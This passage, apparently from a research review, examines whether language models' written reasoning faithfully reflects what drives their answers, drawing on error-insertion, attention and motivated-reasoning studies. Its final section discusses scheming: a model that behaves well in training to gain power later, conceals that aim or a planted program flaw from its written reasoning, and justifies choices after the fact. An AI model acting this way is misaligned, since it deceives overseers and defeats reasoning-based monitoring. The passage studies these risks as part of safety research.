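They also let the model continue freely after an error, and sorted 60 of the results by hand. In 73.3 percent, the model pointed out the error and fixed it. In 10 percent, it added an odd step to get back to the right total, such as turning 252 + 175 into "252 + 500 - 325". In another 13.3 percent, it carried the error through to a wrong total but then gave the right answer anyway. It followed the error to a wrong answer in only 3.3 percent. The odd steps and unexplained right answers look like defenses of a total the model had reached by other means. The corrections are harder to interpret, because a model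 may notice a mistake by checking the step or by seeing that the step won't lead to the answer it already has. Lanham and colleagues' error test counts all three kinds of right answer as signs of unfaithfulness, and Kang and colleagues object that this treats honest corrections as unfaithful.

To see how the model resisted the changed number, the researchers examined its attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. When they made the model use attention patterns from unchanged sums, it followed the changed number 73.3 percent of the time, up from 21.1 percent. With patterns from other changed sums, it did so 14.7 percent of the time, so fixing the pattern did not itself cause the increase. The model had apparently detected the inconsistency and shifted its attention away from the changed number.

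Forcing a model's attention is also an unusual intervention, so this experiment can't show exactly what happens when a model does an ordinary sum. It does suggest that the written steps contribute more in ordinary use than the simple error test indicates. It also offers another explanation of why errors spread more on hard tasks. A model that can do a problem easily is more likely to detect a false step and work around it. Jia and Mu's results on easy problems may therefore partly reflect good error detection rather than written steps that had no effect on the answer.

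In the lookup problems, by contrast, editing the text had a larger effect than changing the activations. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A model can easily detect that 611 doesn't match 511, but one invented name looks no more wrong than another, and each written step gives the name only once.

### An audience, a motive or a hidden cause?

Few researchers have tested whether theories of human rationalization apply to language models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies with ten models. People in one of the original studies read about a 2007 energy law. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

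No model's answers closely followed the human pattern. The researchers compared how people and models ranked the versions of each study, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest score for any model in any study was 0.53. Many models also declined to give an opinion, and only three answered often enough for the researchers to include in all four comparisons. The match did not improve when the researchers asked for reasons along with the ratings, or when, in one study, they gave models the original participants' demographic traits.

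The results from Pate and colleagues are weak evidence that models lack motivated reasoning. A reminder about party loyalty affects people because they belong to parties and care what fellow members think, but a model without an assigned identity belongs to no party. Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models showed humanlike motivated reasoning when they played characters with political and other traits. Pate and colleagues also did not analyze the reasons that the models wrote, so their results don't show whether those reasons came before or after the opinions.

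They also found that people's support for a policy closely matched how strong they found the arguments for it, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured this. The correlations were lower for every model. People who rate arguments to suit their opinions would also produce a close match, so the higher correlations don't necessarily mean that people are more reasonable than models.

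Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use language models as a model of people. They propose that a person acts by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" She follows explicit norms, which she can put into words, and implicit norms, which are habits formed by repetition that she may be unable to state, such as how far to stand from a stranger in conversation. On this theory, a morally dumbfounded person is following an implicit norm. Deliberation is a long chain of thought, which a distracting task interrupts, but following an implicit norm takes only a short one. That would explain why distraction can leave people with fewer reasons but the same verdict.

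In motivated reasoning, an implicit norm controls the explicit reasoning. Leibo and colleagues imagine a supporter of gun control reading figures on whether a gun ban reduced crime. He first sees that crime fell in many cities with the ban, which supports his view. He then remembers that he ought to compare proportions, and finds that cities without the ban did better. He decides that those cities must have been different to begin with, so the comparison is unfair, and returns to his first reading. Each step seems sensible, but his political identity determined which steps he took. A person who is good with numbers may be better at finding such objections.

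This account suits language models better than Haidt's, Mercier and Sperber's or Kurzban's, because it doesn't require the speaker to want anything from a listener. But that fit isn't independent evidence for the theory, since Leibo and colleagues built it from language models and did not test it on them. They also hold that people can't reason their way out of an implicit norm. If the same were true of everything a model learns in training, misleading text would seldom change its answers. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, however, misleading text changed more than half of the answers to questions about anachronisms.

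A model has something like an audience, mostly during training, when people or programs reward responses that look good. Kang and colleagues note that training on human preferences doesn't distinguish reasoning that the model uses from justification that merely sounds plausible. Models also learn from text in which people defend their opinions to one another, so they could acquire the form of human self-justification without having a reputation to protect.

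The evidence for a motive is weaker. Training that rewards correct answers may make a model return to the right total after someone inserts an error, but a tendency to reach correct answers is very different from a wish to look good or to support a party. Hidden causes are the best established of the three. The professor's opinion, the shift in attention and the translation feature all affected answers, or were active when models produced them, without necessarily appearing in the text. In this respect the models resemble Nisbett and Wilson's subjects more than Kurzban's press secretary.

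### Undisclosed aims and longer tasks

Some researchers worry about a more serious kind of hidden cause. In a 2023 report on "scheming", Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model could leave this aim out of its written reasoning and give other, acceptable reasons for what it did.

How well a model's written reasoning could conceal a hidden aim depends partly on how much thinking the aim requires. A model trying to hide a flaw in a large program may have to work out where to put the flaw, which tests would catch it and how to explain the change. If that is too much for a single forward pass, the model has to write down some of the plan, where a reader might find it. But a model that only has to recommend one of two suppliers could favor one immediately and then write plausible reasons for the choice. Reading the reasoning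 is therefore a weaker safeguard for simple choices than for complicated plans. Even when a model writes out a complicated plan, it might omit the plan's purpose, as the distilled models omitted the cue that their reasoning was helping them act on.

Jia and Mu see two further problems with monitoring models by reading their reasoning. On easy tasks, the text may not affect the answer, and on hard tasks, a model may follow a bad step to its conclusion before anyone intervenes. The second problem is less serious if the monitor can read the whole text before the answer takes effect.

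The researchers supplied the cues and errors in these experiments themselves, and none of the models had a known secret aim. The results therefore show that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but they don't show that any model conceals a purpose. Most of the models whose reasoning was altered were fairly small, and most of the questions were short, with one correct answer. Jia and Mu altered one step at a time and did not test models with 70 billion or more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Lewis-Lim and colleagues say that planning and longer tasks, such as software engineering, still need study.

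Kang and colleagues doubt that a model depends on its written reasoning throughout a long task, even though the whole task is usually too hard to finish in one pass. They accept that written reasoning probably matters more on harder tasks, but point out that each step of a hard task is much easier than the whole. A model that needs its notes to complete a week's work could still make many of the individual decisions immediately and justify them afterward.
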